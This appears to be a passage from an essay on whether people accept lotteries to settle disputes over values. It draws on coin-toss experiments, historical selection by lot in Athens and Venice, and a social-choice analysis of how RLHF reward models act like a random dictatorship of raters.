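*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments in the Netherlands on whether people would let a coin decide. In the main scenario, a car crash leaves a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man close to death, and the hospital has one free place in intensive care. The man caused the crash, which favours the woman, but he probably has more years left to live.

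In one group of students, 59% judged the arguments for each patient to be equally strong. In a second group, which chose what to do, only 17% wanted to toss a coin. The table compares this scenario with four others.

| Scenario | Students | Called the two sides equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: what is most appropriate? | 119 | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care: what is fairest? | 90 | 76% | 36% |
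| One kidney, two patients | 152 | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 127 | 42% | 30% |
| Going to a play or a concert | 159 | 42% | 52% |

The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant in the three medical cases but not in the other two, so people seem willing to toss a coin to settle an evening out but not when a life is at stake.

The gap alone does not show that anyone was inconsistent. Different people answered the two questions, and someone who thinks the reasons are equal may pick a patient arbitrarily. But another experiment, with 152 participants, makes this explanation less convincing. When the third option was to toss a coin, 30% chose it, compared with 67% when it was to "use a random device" and 78% when it was to give the two victims an equal chance. The last wording might suggest trying to save both, but a coin is a random device. A poll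 on whether every value system deserves a fair chance could therefore get a very different answer from one that described the draw itself.

Keren and Teigen call a coin toss inappropriate but fair. Their data support "fair" only relative to other ways of leaving the decision to chance. They asked 144 students to rate a coin toss from 0 to 10, and those who saw the original scenario first gave it an average of 3.3 for acceptability and 2.8 for fairness. When the coin was compared with drawing a name, going by room number, or asking a nurse to decide, 39% ranked it fairest. Keren and Teigen explain that a coin distributes chances equally, but people also expect a decision about someone's life to rest on reasons.

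In one version, both patients were middle-aged women, with no reason to favour either. Students who saw this version first rated the coin's acceptability at 3.0, about the same as in the original scenario, but those who had just rated the original scenario gave it 5.5. Reflective endpoints are more like the old woman and the young man, because there are different reasons to favour each. People may keep looking for a decisive argument even when there isn't one.

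### What makes a coin more acceptable

More people favoured the coin in the same scenario when the doctors were deadlocked. In an experiment with 314 students, 23% of those choosing what to do in the ordinary version wanted the coin. This rose to 48% when the two doctors were adamant about their own preferences, and to 40% when a third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea, though most participants still rejected the coin. Supporters of A and B who still disagreed after they had finished reflecting would be in a similar deadlock.

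Suspicion of bias also made a lottery more acceptable. Eighty-one people rated three ways of allocating a kidney. Tossing a coin averaged 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient, and 5.5 when one of them was the doctor's distant relative. This fits Stone's view that the purpose of a lottery is to keep out bad reasons. But participants did not reject the doctor's own judgment. They rated giving the kidney to the relative at 6.2 when one patient was the relative and 6.0 when the other was, compared with 6.1 and 5.0 for the coin.

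Making the result less drastic did not lead more students to choose the coin. In one version the hospital had two intensive care units, a new one with an 80% chance of survival and an old one with a 40% chance. Among 90 students, 29% of those who read this version chose the coin, compared with 31% of those who read the original. Compensating the losers of an endpoint lottery might therefore leave them better off without making the draw more popular.

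Part of the objection seems to be about responsibility. Keren and Teigen recount how Michigan's supreme court reprimanded a judge who had tossed a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. In New York, a judge tossed a coin to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. Critics said that the judge owed the public a reasoned decision, not that either sentence was wrong. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Beattie and colleagues, 63% of participants would rather have had someone they knew toss a coin than decide for themselves which of two sisters got a family piano. The stakes there were lower than in a choice about a life, and someone else would have tossed the coin.

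People may also tolerate chance better when it is less visible. Italy reached the final of the 1968 European football championship by winning a coin toss after a drawn semi-final. The organizers later replaced the toss with penalty kicks, which also involve a lot of luck but look like a test of skill. The same preference could make people more comfortable with values that prevailed through historical accident than with values chosen by an open lottery, although the lottery is easier to check for bias.

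Equal treatment of rivals can't explain all of this. Keren and Teigen mention an unpublished experiment in which a doctor can't decide between two treatments for one cancer patient and tosses a coin. Participants still strongly disliked the coin toss. If people feel the same way about their own lives, someone torn between solitude and community may not want to choose by rolling a die, even though no other person stands to lose.

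### How losers respond to a fair draw

Those participants judged decisions about other people, whereas Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2006), in *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries*, studied people who had a stake in the outcome. In one game, a player proposes one of several options and the other player accepts or rejects it. The researchers added a fair option, which was an even division in some games and an unbiased draw in others. Players accepted and rejected proposals in a similar pattern either way, so they treated an even chance as an acceptable substitute for an even share.

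In a second game, a random draw chose the offer. Players accepted a lopsided result more readily if the draw had been unbiased than if the odds had favoured one side. This is encouraging for an endpoint lottery as long as people agree on what counts as unbiased. A's supporters may think odds of 40–35–25 treat every person equally, while C's supporters may think they favour A. The experiment suggests that people who see the odds as tilted will be less willing to accept defeat.

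Even a very small chance of getting a better role can affect how people bargain. Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2008) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The proposer has an advantage. The researchers varied each player's chance of getting that role over 20 rounds with changing partners. Players with a 1% chance received significantly lower offers and accepted more often than players with no chance.

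A designer could exploit this. If A's supporters gave A 98% of the weight and B and C 1% each, the supporters of B and C might protest less than if they had no chance at all, though their prospects would barely have improved. Their acceptance would therefore be weak evidence that the weights were fair.

### Sharing chances and sharing money

The people who control a decision also have to be willing to give up some of their control. Michał Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec tested this with 128 people in Amsterdam, in a 2010 article that forms part of Le Lec (2019), *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale*. One member of each pair, the "dictator", divided ten tokens between the two of them, and the other had no say. What a token meant varied:

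- In the certain version, each token was a tenth of a prize.
- In the independent version, it was a 10% chance of a prize, with a separate draw for each player, so both could win or both could lose.
- In the competitive version, it was also a 10% chance, but exactly one player won.

The competitive version most resembles an endpoint lottery. There, a dictator who cares only about results and prefers winning should keep every token, because sharing chances can't produce an equal result. A dictator who cares only about the equality of chances should give away the same number of tokens in the independent and competitive versions.

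The median dictator gave nothing in every version, so Krawczyk and Le Lec looked separately at the 35 dictators who gave at least one token in the certain version. With a prize of €20 for either player, these relatively generous dictators gave an average of 2.43 tokens in the certain version and 1.98 in the independent one. In the competitive version, where only one player could win, they gave 1.34 and so kept about 87% of the chances.

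Those averages fit neither simple theory and suggest that equal chances and equal results both matter to people, as the mixed criteria in welfare theory assume. But individuals varied a great deal. About 32% of the 35 behaved as if only chances mattered and 15% as if only results did, while 25% fitted both descriptions and 28% fitted neither. Some may have given a token or two just to look kind.

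Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013), in *Dictating Risk*, reached a similar conclusion from related games. People who gave more money in the ordinary dictator game were more likely to equalize chances in the risky versions. Dictators generally gave less when the recipient's payment was uncertain.

In a 2016 comment, Krawczyk and Le Lec agreed that both concerns probably matter but thought these data were weak evidence for it. The most comparable versions, in which tokens were either money for both players or chances for both, showed no significant difference in giving. In other versions, dictators kept certain money but gave away chances, and a 1% chance of $10 may be worth less than ten cents to a recipient who dislikes risk. Recipients also saw only what they had won. In the certain version this usually revealed how much the dictator had given, but in the risky versions recipients could mistake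 selfishness for bad luck. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2016) replied to these points in a paper also called *Dictating the Risk*.

The organizers of an endpoint lottery could similarly hide an unfair draw, because the result alone doesn't show whether it was fair. To prevent this, they would have to publish the weights and let people check the device beforehand.

### Changing one's mind after the draw

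People who choose fairly before a draw may not stand by that choice later. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, had 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego, allocate lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. The winning family received a real donation of $10. In each round, a computer had already assigned 10 of the 20 tickets, and the participant assigned the rest.

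Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to family A. A participant who wants equal chances will give the other ten to family B. The participant then learns that the winning ticket is one of those ten, so B has won. If the participant may now reassign those ten, should B keep them all, or should each family get five?

Splitting them gives A a 75% chance overall, because A has a 50% chance of winning with the computer's tickets and gets half of the remaining 50%. The split looks fair to someone who considers only the tickets that can still win, but it amounts to the second toss that Machina's mother refused to hold after one of her children had lost.

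Many participants did what she refused to do when they got an unexpected chance to revise. The most common pattern was to equalize the families' total chances at first and then divide the remaining tickets five and five. Experience with the task didn't make this less common. The timing of the first decision had a similar effect. People who decided only after learning that one of their tickets would win were 34 percentage points less likely to equalize total chances than those who decided before the draw, and 35 points more likely to split their own tickets evenly.

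This could be a failure of self-control, which people would want to prevent if they expected it. Andreoni and colleagues tested this by letting participants commit to their first choice. Roughly 40% strictly preferred to commit and 30% strictly preferred to stay flexible. But the people most likely to switch were especially likely to want flexibility, and many who committed may just have wanted to avoid entering their choice twice. When participants had to write a full plan in advance, many equalized total chances and also planned to split their own tickets evenly if one of them won. They seem to have followed a simple rule of treating the families equally whenever they made a decision, without noticing or minding how this changed the overall odds.

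Support for an endpoint lottery before the draw may therefore poorly predict how people will feel once A has won. Even people with no stake in the outcome might then think it fair to draw again, and B's supporters would have a much stronger motive to think so. A public promise might bind people to the result better than a private choice on a computer screen did. If it didn't, the organizers would need a way to enforce the first draw, or they would in effect be running a different lottery from the one they announced.

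### From prizes to power over others

The real prizes in these experiments were worth about as much as a meal, the larger stakes were imaginary, and nobody won control over anyone else. The closest case to a dispute over a shared future is a survey, cited by Keren and Teigen, in which Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997) asked a large representative sample in Switzerland about ways to choose a site for nuclear waste. Only 26% found a lottery acceptable. It was less acceptable than negotiation, a decision by foreign experts, or the existing procedure, which ends with a vote in parliament.

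Like a winning endpoint, a waste site imposes a lasting result on people who didn't want it. But some sites are safer than others, so people have a good reason to prefer experts to a lottery. That reason doesn't apply to endpoints if there are no moral facts, because then no expert can say which endpoint is correct.

The medical scenarios probably make a lottery look better than it would in a real dispute about values, because they leave few alternatives. There is one bed or one kidney, and in the crash scenario the doctors have to act at once. People choosing between endpoints could keep talking, divide the resources or settle on m. But nobody choosing between endpoints is neutral, which could make a lottery more acceptable to them, since bias was one of the few things that made the coin more acceptable in the scenarios. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

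Popularity wouldn't settle whether the lottery is fair. Keren and Teigen think a random draw is the most sensible choice in their two medical scenarios, though most of their participants rejected it. People can also accept a procedure that gives them very little, as the players did when they accepted worse offers in return for a 1% chance.

Acceptance still matters in practice because losers who reject the procedure can refuse to cooperate with the winner, at least until AI systems make their cooperation unnecessary.

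## What institutions that fill offices by lot show

Some institutions have asked people to accept a draw when far more than an experimental prize was at stake, though none gave the winner permanent control over everyone's future. The best-documented cases show what safeguards people added to a draw when they had to live under its result. They can't show how often such draws fail, because they tend to be the ones that lasted or made news.

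### Annual offices in Athens

The *Athenian Constitution*, a fourth-century BC work attributed to Aristotle, describes how Athens chose nearly all its routine officials by lot. The city drew 50 members from each of ten tribes for the Council of Five Hundred, which prepared the business of the citizens' Assembly. It also drew lots for the treasurers of Athena, the market inspectors and the Eleven who ran the prison. Most of these officials served for one year. A citizen could sit on the Council only twice and hold any other civilian office only once.

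Officials chosen by lot had to pass a public hearing before taking office. The nine archons, for example, had to answer questions about their parents, taxes and military service. Anyone could accuse them, and a court made the final decision. The questions tested whether someone was a citizen in good standing, not whether they would be good at the job. During the year, the Assembly voted ten times on whether to keep the officials in office. Auditors then checked their accounts, and anyone convicted of embezzlement had to repay ten times the amount they had taken.

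Athens elected its generals and could re-elect them without limit. It also elected the military treasurer and the superintendent of springs. Athenians probably trusted luck to fill jobs that most citizens could do, but not jobs in which one incompetent person could lose a war or the water supply. Control over the whole future is more like a general's job. But elections and accountability had their own dangers. After the battle of Arginusae, the Athenians condemned ten generals in a single decision, including some who had not taken part in the battle.

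The size of the Council also limited the effect of luck. If 35% of the eligible citizens had shared B's values, a random council of 500 would have had about 175 such members, and rarely fewer than 150 or more than 200. With A, B and C represented in proportion, no group would have had a majority, so members would have had a reason to look for something like m. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) describes the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's modern proposal for legislatures chosen by lot, which also relies on size, with about 300 members serving staggered three-year terms.

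Athens tried dividing power into equal terms and drawing lots only for the order. The ten tribes took turns presiding over the Council for 35 or 36 days each, and no tribe could do much in that time to stop the next one from taking its turn. In 411 BC, a group of oligarchs planned a similar rotation in which four councils would govern for a year each, with a lot deciding which went first. A temporary council of 400 would rule until the rotation began. The Four Hundred took over the government but never started the rotation, and the Athenians deposed them after about four months.

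### Lots and elections in Venice

From 1268 to 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the doge, by alternating lots with elections. The voters came from the Great Council, a body of nobles with about 480 members in 1268.

| Round | Method | Who came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 electors |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 |
| 3 | Election, 7 of 9 must approve | 40 electors |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 |
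| 5 | Election, 9 of 12 must approve | 25 electors |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 |
| 7 | Election, 7 of 9 must approve | 45 electors |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 |
| 9 | Election, 9 of 11 must approve | 41 electors |
| 10 | Election, 25 of 41 must approve | The doge |

The Venetians used lots throughout the procedure to pick electors, but not to pick the doge. Under an earlier version of the rules, the last 40 electors tied in 1229 and had to draw lots to settle the election. The Venetians then added a 41st elector.

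Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, thinks the aim was to stop a family or faction from planting its own candidate and gaining permanent control. Since nobody could predict who would be in the last group of electors, it was hard to know whom to bribe. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, worked out how a minority would do against a single rival faction. In a large electorate, their formula gives the minority these chances of choosing the doge:

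| Minority's share of voters | Venetian procedure | One ballot drawn at random | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| 40% | 33% | 40% | 0% |

Large minorities therefore had a real chance of winning, and small ones had almost none. In an electorate of 480, a faction with fewer than 21 members could not win, because it could not form a majority of the last 41 electors. Like the minimum level of support that Heitzig and Simmons suggest, this procedure excludes small groups whether or not they are spoilers. Even C, with 25%, would get only half the chance that a proportional lottery would give it.

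The procedure also made factions negotiate. Most elections required approval from at least three quarters of a small group, so one side often couldn't get its way alone. By the same formula, if a minority makes up 25%, there is about a 40% chance that at some point neither side will have enough votes and they will have to bargain. A lucky draw could therefore give a minority a veto in a committee without giving it control of the state, which makes a compromise like m much easier to reach than under a plain draw.

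These results assume two factions whose members never change sides. Mowbray and Gollmann also simulated 10,000 elections with many candidates and randomly generated preferences. One candidate won 20–25% of the time, which suggests that the procedure amplifies small advantages. This is weak evidence that it finds good compromises, since there may be no good compromise among randomly generated preferences.

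Doges held office for life, but Venice restricted their power in other ways. New doges had to sign a promise, which grew from about a dozen pages to more than 300, according to History Walks Venice's *The Doge*. Voters also preferred older candidates, and the median doge served for only six years. A few had to resign. Old age would not limit how long AI systems could enforce an endpoint.

The procedure also did not help anyone outside the pool. Of the 75 doges it produced, 70 came from families that had held a seat on the Great Council in 1297.

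### A patriarch for life

The Coptic Orthodox Church in Egypt comes closer to a single draw without revision. Its patriarch normally serves for life, and Shenouda III had led the church for four decades when he died in March 2012. Egypt Independent's *Coptic Christians have a new shepherd* describes how the church replaced him. A committee of nine clerics and nine laypeople cut 17 candidates to five, and 2,256 leading Copts then voted to keep three. In November, a blindfolded altar boy drew Bishop Tawadros's name from a bowl.

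By then, the draw probably mattered much less than the screening. The Associated Press (2012) reported that all three finalists were consensus candidates who had stayed out of disputes within the church and with other groups. In the running example, this would be like excluding a, b and c, and then drawing lots among three versions of m. This is a sensible use of a lottery, but the compromise comes from the vote.

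Copts also have a reason to accept the result because they traditionally believe that the draw reflects God's will and so isn't arbitrary. Most people in an endpoint lottery would lack that reason.

### The Swiss vote on drawing judges

In 2021, Swiss voters rejected a plan for selecting federal judges that also combined screening with a lottery. Parliament elects these judges for six-year terms and divides the seats among the parties. No one without a party has joined the Federal Supreme Court since 1943, according to Verfassungsblog's *Independent Selection of Judges via Competence Evaluation and Lot* (2021). Judges also pay money to their party.

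The Swiss government's *Judge initiative* summarizes a proposed system in which experts would have selected qualified candidates and judges would have been chosen from them by lot. The judges could have served until five years after retirement age without standing for re-election. Parliament could have dismissed them only for serious violations of duty or permanent inability to serve. On 28 November, 68.1% of voters rejected the proposal, including a majority in every canton.

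Many voters seem to have agreed with the criticism of the existing system but disliked the proposed lottery. In gfs.bern's post-vote survey, *VOX-Analyse November 2021* (2022), 51% of those who had voted agreed that the current method keeps out the best candidates, for example because people without a party have no chance. Half agreed that judges who fear losing re-election can hardly be independent. But 57% agreed that a draw would pick the luckiest people rather than the most able, and 40% of No voters gave the lottery itself as a reason for their vote.

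This fits the experiments in which people rejected a coin toss even though they thought the arguments were balanced, and here the institution was real. But it isn't a clean test of attitudes to lotteries, because the plan would also have ended re-election and no established party supported it. Bühlmann (2023), in *Nein zur «Lotterie», aber Anstoss für Reformdiskussionen zum Wahlverfahren für die Judikative*, adds that many former federal judges said they had never felt under pressure.

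The complaint about luck leaves out the screening, which would have ensured that everyone in the draw was qualified. But screening gives power to the people who do it. Verfassungsblog points out that the fewer candidates the experts put forward, the more influence they have, and the more tempting it becomes to influence the experts. With only one name, the draw would be a formality. To address this, the initiative would have made the expert committee independent of political bodies and given its members a single 12-year term.

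An endpoint lottery would need similar screening to keep out disastrous endpoints. This would be much harder because the parties disagree in part about which values are good enough to enter the draw, whereas lawyers can often agree on whether someone knows the law.

The Swiss government also objected that a draw couldn't guarantee a balanced court. Switzerland had 38 federal judges at the time, so the risk of imbalance was fairly small. If a quarter of the qualified candidates shared an outlook, 38 independent draws would give them between 5 and 14 seats about 94% of the time. A single draw for control of everything would leave one outlook in full control.

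### A tied seat in Virginia

In January 2018, a random draw decided whether one party would control a chamber of Virginia's legislature. Democrats had nearly eliminated a large Republican majority in the House of Delegates, and one seat was still in dispute. The Democrat, Shelly Simonds, won a recount by one vote. Three judges then ruled that a ballot with both candidates marked, but a slash through the mark for Simonds, counted for the Republican, David Yancey, which tied the race (Suderman 2018, *Republican wins hotly contested Virginia race after name is drawn from bowl*).

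Republican David Yancey and his opponent, Simonds, were tied at 11,608 votes each in a Virginia House race. State law called for a draw, and an official pulled Yancey's name out of a ceramic bowl. The Republicans kept a 51–49 majority, whereas a win for Simonds would have split the chamber 50–50 (Axios, *Republican David Yancey wins Virginia House race after all*, 2018).

After losing the draw, Simonds could still ask for another recount, and less than two years later she beat Yancey 58% to 40%, according to Ballotpedia's *Democrats win majority in Virginia House of Delegates, four Republican incumbents defeated*. Her party also won a majority in the chamber.

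Virginia uses a lottery only to break ties, as Stone recommends for equal claims, so a single ballot can greatly change a candidate's chance of winning. Accepting the disputed ballot cut Simonds's chance from 100% to 50%. If officials had instead chosen the winner by drawing one of the two candidates' ballots at random, as in lottery voting, accepting that ballot would have cut her chance by only about 0.002 percentage points. When odds are proportional to votes, people have much less reason to fight over a single vote, though they would still fight over rules that affect millions of votes.

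### Screening, terms and removal

The table compares these cases with a plain endpoint lottery.

| Case | Pool for the draw | Screening | Term | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian officials | Eligible citizens | Hearing after the draw | Usually one year | Ten votes a year |
| Venetian doge | Nobles, drawn as electors | Elections between the draws | Life | A few forced to resign |
| Coptic patriarch | Three finalists | Committee, then a vote | Life | No regular vote |
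| Swiss judges (rejected plan) | Approved candidates | Experts | Until up to five years after retirement age | Serious violations or inability |
| Virginia delegate | Two candidates | A tied election | Two years | Next election |
| Plain endpoint lottery | All endpoints | None | Permanent | None |

Athens tested its officials lightly, but gave them short terms and could remove them easily. The institutions with long terms screened candidates much more carefully, or used lots only to choose the electors. Unlike any of these institutions, a plain endpoint lottery combines the least screening with the longest term.

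This pattern is suggestive at best, because other cases might not fit it. Even where an institution lasted for centuries, choosing by lot may not have been the reason. Venice was also rich, hard to invade and ruled by a small group of families with a common interest in keeping order. All these institutions expected to fill the same office again, so they provide no evidence about how losers behave when there will never be another draw or election.

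### Making the draw trustworthy

Even a fair procedure can give biased results if the device used for the draw is faulty. On 1 December 1969, the US government drew birth dates to decide the order in which young men would be drafted during the Vietnam War. Officials put 366 capsules, one for each possible date, into a box month by month and did not mix them well enough. Dates late in the year tended to be drawn early. The average position was 121.5 for December dates and 201 for January dates, while the expected average in a fair draw was about 183.5 for both. The government later called men whose birth dates were in the first 195 positions, which included 26 of the 31 dates in December but only 14 in January.

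Nobody had to cheat to cause this bias, and people noticed it only because the draw gave them 366 results to compare. An endpoint lottery would produce only one result, so people would have to test the device beforehand.

Mowbray and Gollmann suspect the Venetians had a similar problem in mind. Their first two rounds reduced 480 people to 30 and then to nine, perhaps because 480 balls are hard to mix in an urn and 30 are easy. The person drawing the balls was another weakness. From 1328, a designated official prayed at St Mark's on election day and then took the first boy he saw to draw them. A faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him to the right place at the right time.

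Modern methods can combine random numbers from several sources so that the result is random if any one of them is. Suppose the supporters of A, B and C each choose a number from 0 to 99 and deposit it in a sealed envelope. Officials open the envelopes together, add the numbers and keep the last two digits. A wins if the result is below 40, B if it is from 40 to 74, and C if it is 75 or higher. As long as one group chooses its number at random and keeps it secret, the other two can't change the odds. Each group can therefore protect the draw without trusting its rivals, although the groups still have to agree on the weights.

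### Why donors sometimes prefer a draw

An office usually goes to one person, so it can't easily be divided, but people also draw lots for money, which they could easily split. In a donor lottery, contributors pool their money, and one winner decides which charities get all of it. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool has a 5% chance of directing the whole amount, so they still direct $5,000 on average.

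The draw can be worthwhile because researching charities takes the same time however much money is being given. Suppose careful research takes time worth $3,000 and makes each dollar do 20% more good. For someone giving $5,000, the improvement is worth only $1,000, so the research isn't worthwhile. For someone directing $100,000, the improvement is worth $20,000, a net gain of $17,000. The lottery gives each $5,000 contributor a 5% chance of that net gain, or $850 in expectation, even if they don't enjoy gambling or care whether the procedure is fair.

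This supports an endpoint lottery only if the endpoints also need a lot of resources to do anything well. It is hard to think of research that would need more than a quarter of all future resources. Some projects might, though, as in the earlier example where A and B each needed at least half.

Donors also choose whether to take part. Those who distrust the other contributors can give their money away themselves, and those who enter and lose give up control of only one donation. Similarly, C did better in the earlier example by taking a guaranteed quarter of the resources and staying out of the draw.

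## Random dictatorship in data used to train AI

Developers who train an AI system on the judgments of people who disagree can end up with something close to a lottery without anyone choosing to hold one.

### How raters' choices train a model

Developers of language models show people a prompt with two possible answers and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z is

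1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))),

where r is the score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors around a shared opinion. That is reasonable if the raters are checking arithmetic. But if they have different values, fitting one score to all their choices amounts to a voting rule, though nobody chose it as one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the formula that training minimizes as a "hidden ballot box".

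If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the fitted scores will differ by about 0.41, which predicts that split. A model that followed the predicted chances would be blunt 60% of the time, but training can push harder toward the higher score. If the model was equally likely to give either answer beforehand, the odds of a blunt answer become 1.5^β, where β is the strength of the push. The chance of a blunt answer is 60% when β is 1, 69% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 10. The same ratings can therefore produce a model that gives each answer in proportion to its support among raters, or one that almost always gives the majority's answer.

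### The impact of a model

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied models that follow the predicted chances. Every decision is between two options. Their main assumption is that each person's utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an option's features. For a kidney patient, the features might include years spent waiting and years of life gained. People can weight the features differently, but the list of features must be the same for everyone.

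For each decision, let α be the first option's features minus the second's, and let p be the chance that the model picks the first. The model's impact is

ψ = the average of (p − ½) · α over all decisions.

This lists how much more of each feature the model's choices deliver than coin tosses would. A person's welfare from the model is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

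For example, one patient has waited two years longer than another but would gain five fewer years of life. If the model picks the first patient 80% of the time, which is 30 percentage points more often than a coin toss would, the impact is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years of waiting and 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5 years of life. This is worth 3 × 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.3 to someone who values a year of waiting three times as much as a year of life, but −0.9 to someone who values them equally, which is worse than a coin toss.

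Impacts are easier to work with than the model's internal settings because they can be averaged. For any two models, some third model has an impact halfway between theirs. Each person has an ideal impact, which would come from always picking the option they prefer. The expected impact of a random dictatorship is the average of these ideals, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that one fixed model can have this average impact, and so give every person the same expected welfare as the draw.

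A fixed model can match the average exactly unless the average lies on the edge of what models can achieve, in which case the model can only get arbitrarily close. This happens, for instance, when everyone agrees about every decision, because the predicted chances can approach 100% but never reach it. The match is also an average over all decisions, so it may not hold for each question. On a question that divides people 70–30, the fixed model might choose the majority's option only 60% of the time and make up the difference on other questions.

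### Pooled ratings as a draw of raters

Developers who train on pooled ratings may get something close to random dictatorship without intending to. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that if the mix of decisions is the same in training and in use, the fitted model has the same impact as drawing a new rater for each question and answering as that rater would. This is because, when the model fits as well as possible, its errors on individual questions add up to zero for every feature, and the impact depends only on those totals.

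If raters always choose the option they prefer, and each supplies the same share of the ratings on every kind of question, this procedure is equivalent to a random dictatorship weighted by those shares. Someone who rates 500 pairs of answers has 25 times the weight of someone who rates 20, whether or not the developers intended it. If doctors rate only medical questions, they have more weight on those questions and none on others.

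Real raters are less consistent, so they can manipulate the result by exaggerating their preferences. A rater with a mild preference might pick the first answer 60% of the time, but would gain influence by picking it every time. The incentive to exaggerate disappears only in the limit where every rater is completely consistent.

Gibbard's theorem is also less restrictive here, because linear utilities rule out many of the preferences it allows. As long as the value of one decision doesn't depend on how the others turn out, a separate majority vote on every decision would be strategyproof too, so someone who wants honest reports doesn't have to accept a random dictatorship.

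### How much welfare the draw loses

A random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. If 90 people prefer one option by 1 unit each and 10 people prefer the other by 20 units each, the minority's option is better by 110 units in total. The draw still picks the majority's option 90% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. Majority rule would do no better, because it would pick the majority's option every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that for any set of weights, there are preferences under which the draw achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible gain over coin tosses.

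They then estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices and calculated how much welfare an equal-weight random dictatorship would lose compared with maximizing total welfare. The average split in the table is calculated from their figures for the gap between majority and minority.

| Data | Choice between | Average split | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 83–17 | 15.7% |
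| Community Alignment | Two answers from a language model | 80–20 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 76–24 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in a trolley problem | 70–30 | 41.8% |

The extreme pattern in the proof did not appear in the data. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counted for or against an option but disagreed about how much. In the other two datasets, raters disagreed more about whether a feature counted for or against an option.

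A substantial loss is normal even without a passionate minority. If everyone felt equally strongly and every decision split 80–20, the draw would follow the majority 80% of the time. That is 30 percentage points better than a coin toss, out of a possible 50, so the loss would be 40%. The loss in the Community Alignment data was smaller, at 26%, probably because majorities tended to be larger on questions where more was at stake.

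The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. The linear model correctly predicted only 60% of the Moral Machine choices left out of the fitting, compared with 88% of the kidney choices, and its predicted probabilities for the Moral Machine choices were worse than assuming 50% every time. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be noise. All four figures also depend on treating consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, but a person may consistently follow a simple rule without caring much about the result.

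The three main rules were maximizing total welfare, standard training on pooled ratings, and the random dictatorship. Each left some of the 2,387 Community Alignment raters worse off than coin tosses would have. They were the raters whose preferences ran against the overall direction of the model's choices. When choices were highly consistent, welfare varied least from person to person under the random dictatorship, with standard training a distant second.

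A fourth rule maximizes total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a chosen floor. This protects the people harmed by the other rules, but average welfare falls as the floor rises. Most of that loss comes from a small number of people who would otherwise fall below the floor, and everyone else would gain if those people left the pool.

The designer can also set each person's floor at what they would get from the random dictatorship. The rule then selects the highest total that leaves nobody worse off than under the draw. This resembles bargaining models in which a lottery is the disagreement point, except that the designer finds the deal and nobody has to negotiate.

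### Answers that are nobody's favourite

A random dictatorship can produce a compromise when there are only two options at a time. If a model must choose between a and m in the running example, a randomly drawn person will pick m 60% of the time, because B's and C's supporters both prefer m to a. If the model can choose from all five options, a randomly drawn person will never pick m.

Standard training treats m differently. Halpern and colleagues explain that if every answer can have its own score, the fitted scores rank answers by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. If indifference counts as half a preference, m scores 75% against the other four options, the status quo scores 50% and option a scores about 48%. Training that pushed hard toward the highest score would therefore settle on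 m.

This success depends on the list of alternatives. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small language model to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. In one population, three in five people ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the rest ranked red first, then green, then blue. The table adds what a random dictatorship would do.

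| Population | Standard training | Training toward a maximal lottery | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three prefer blue, two prefer red | Blue | Blue | Blue 60%, red 40% |
| The same people, with green available | Red | Blue | Blue 60%, red 40% |
| Circular majorities among three colours | Green | About a third each | A third each |

Adding green, which nobody ranked first, made standard training switch from blue to red. When majority preferences formed a cycle, it settled on one colour for no good reason. Language models make the sensitivity to added options worse because they can produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the scores of unrelated answers.

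The method in the third column, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model so that raters would prefer its answers to those of any rival model at least half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that when raters are very consistent, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons has a smaller worst-case loss of total utility than Nash learning. Its worst case is at most about half as bad as that of standard training pushed to its limit.

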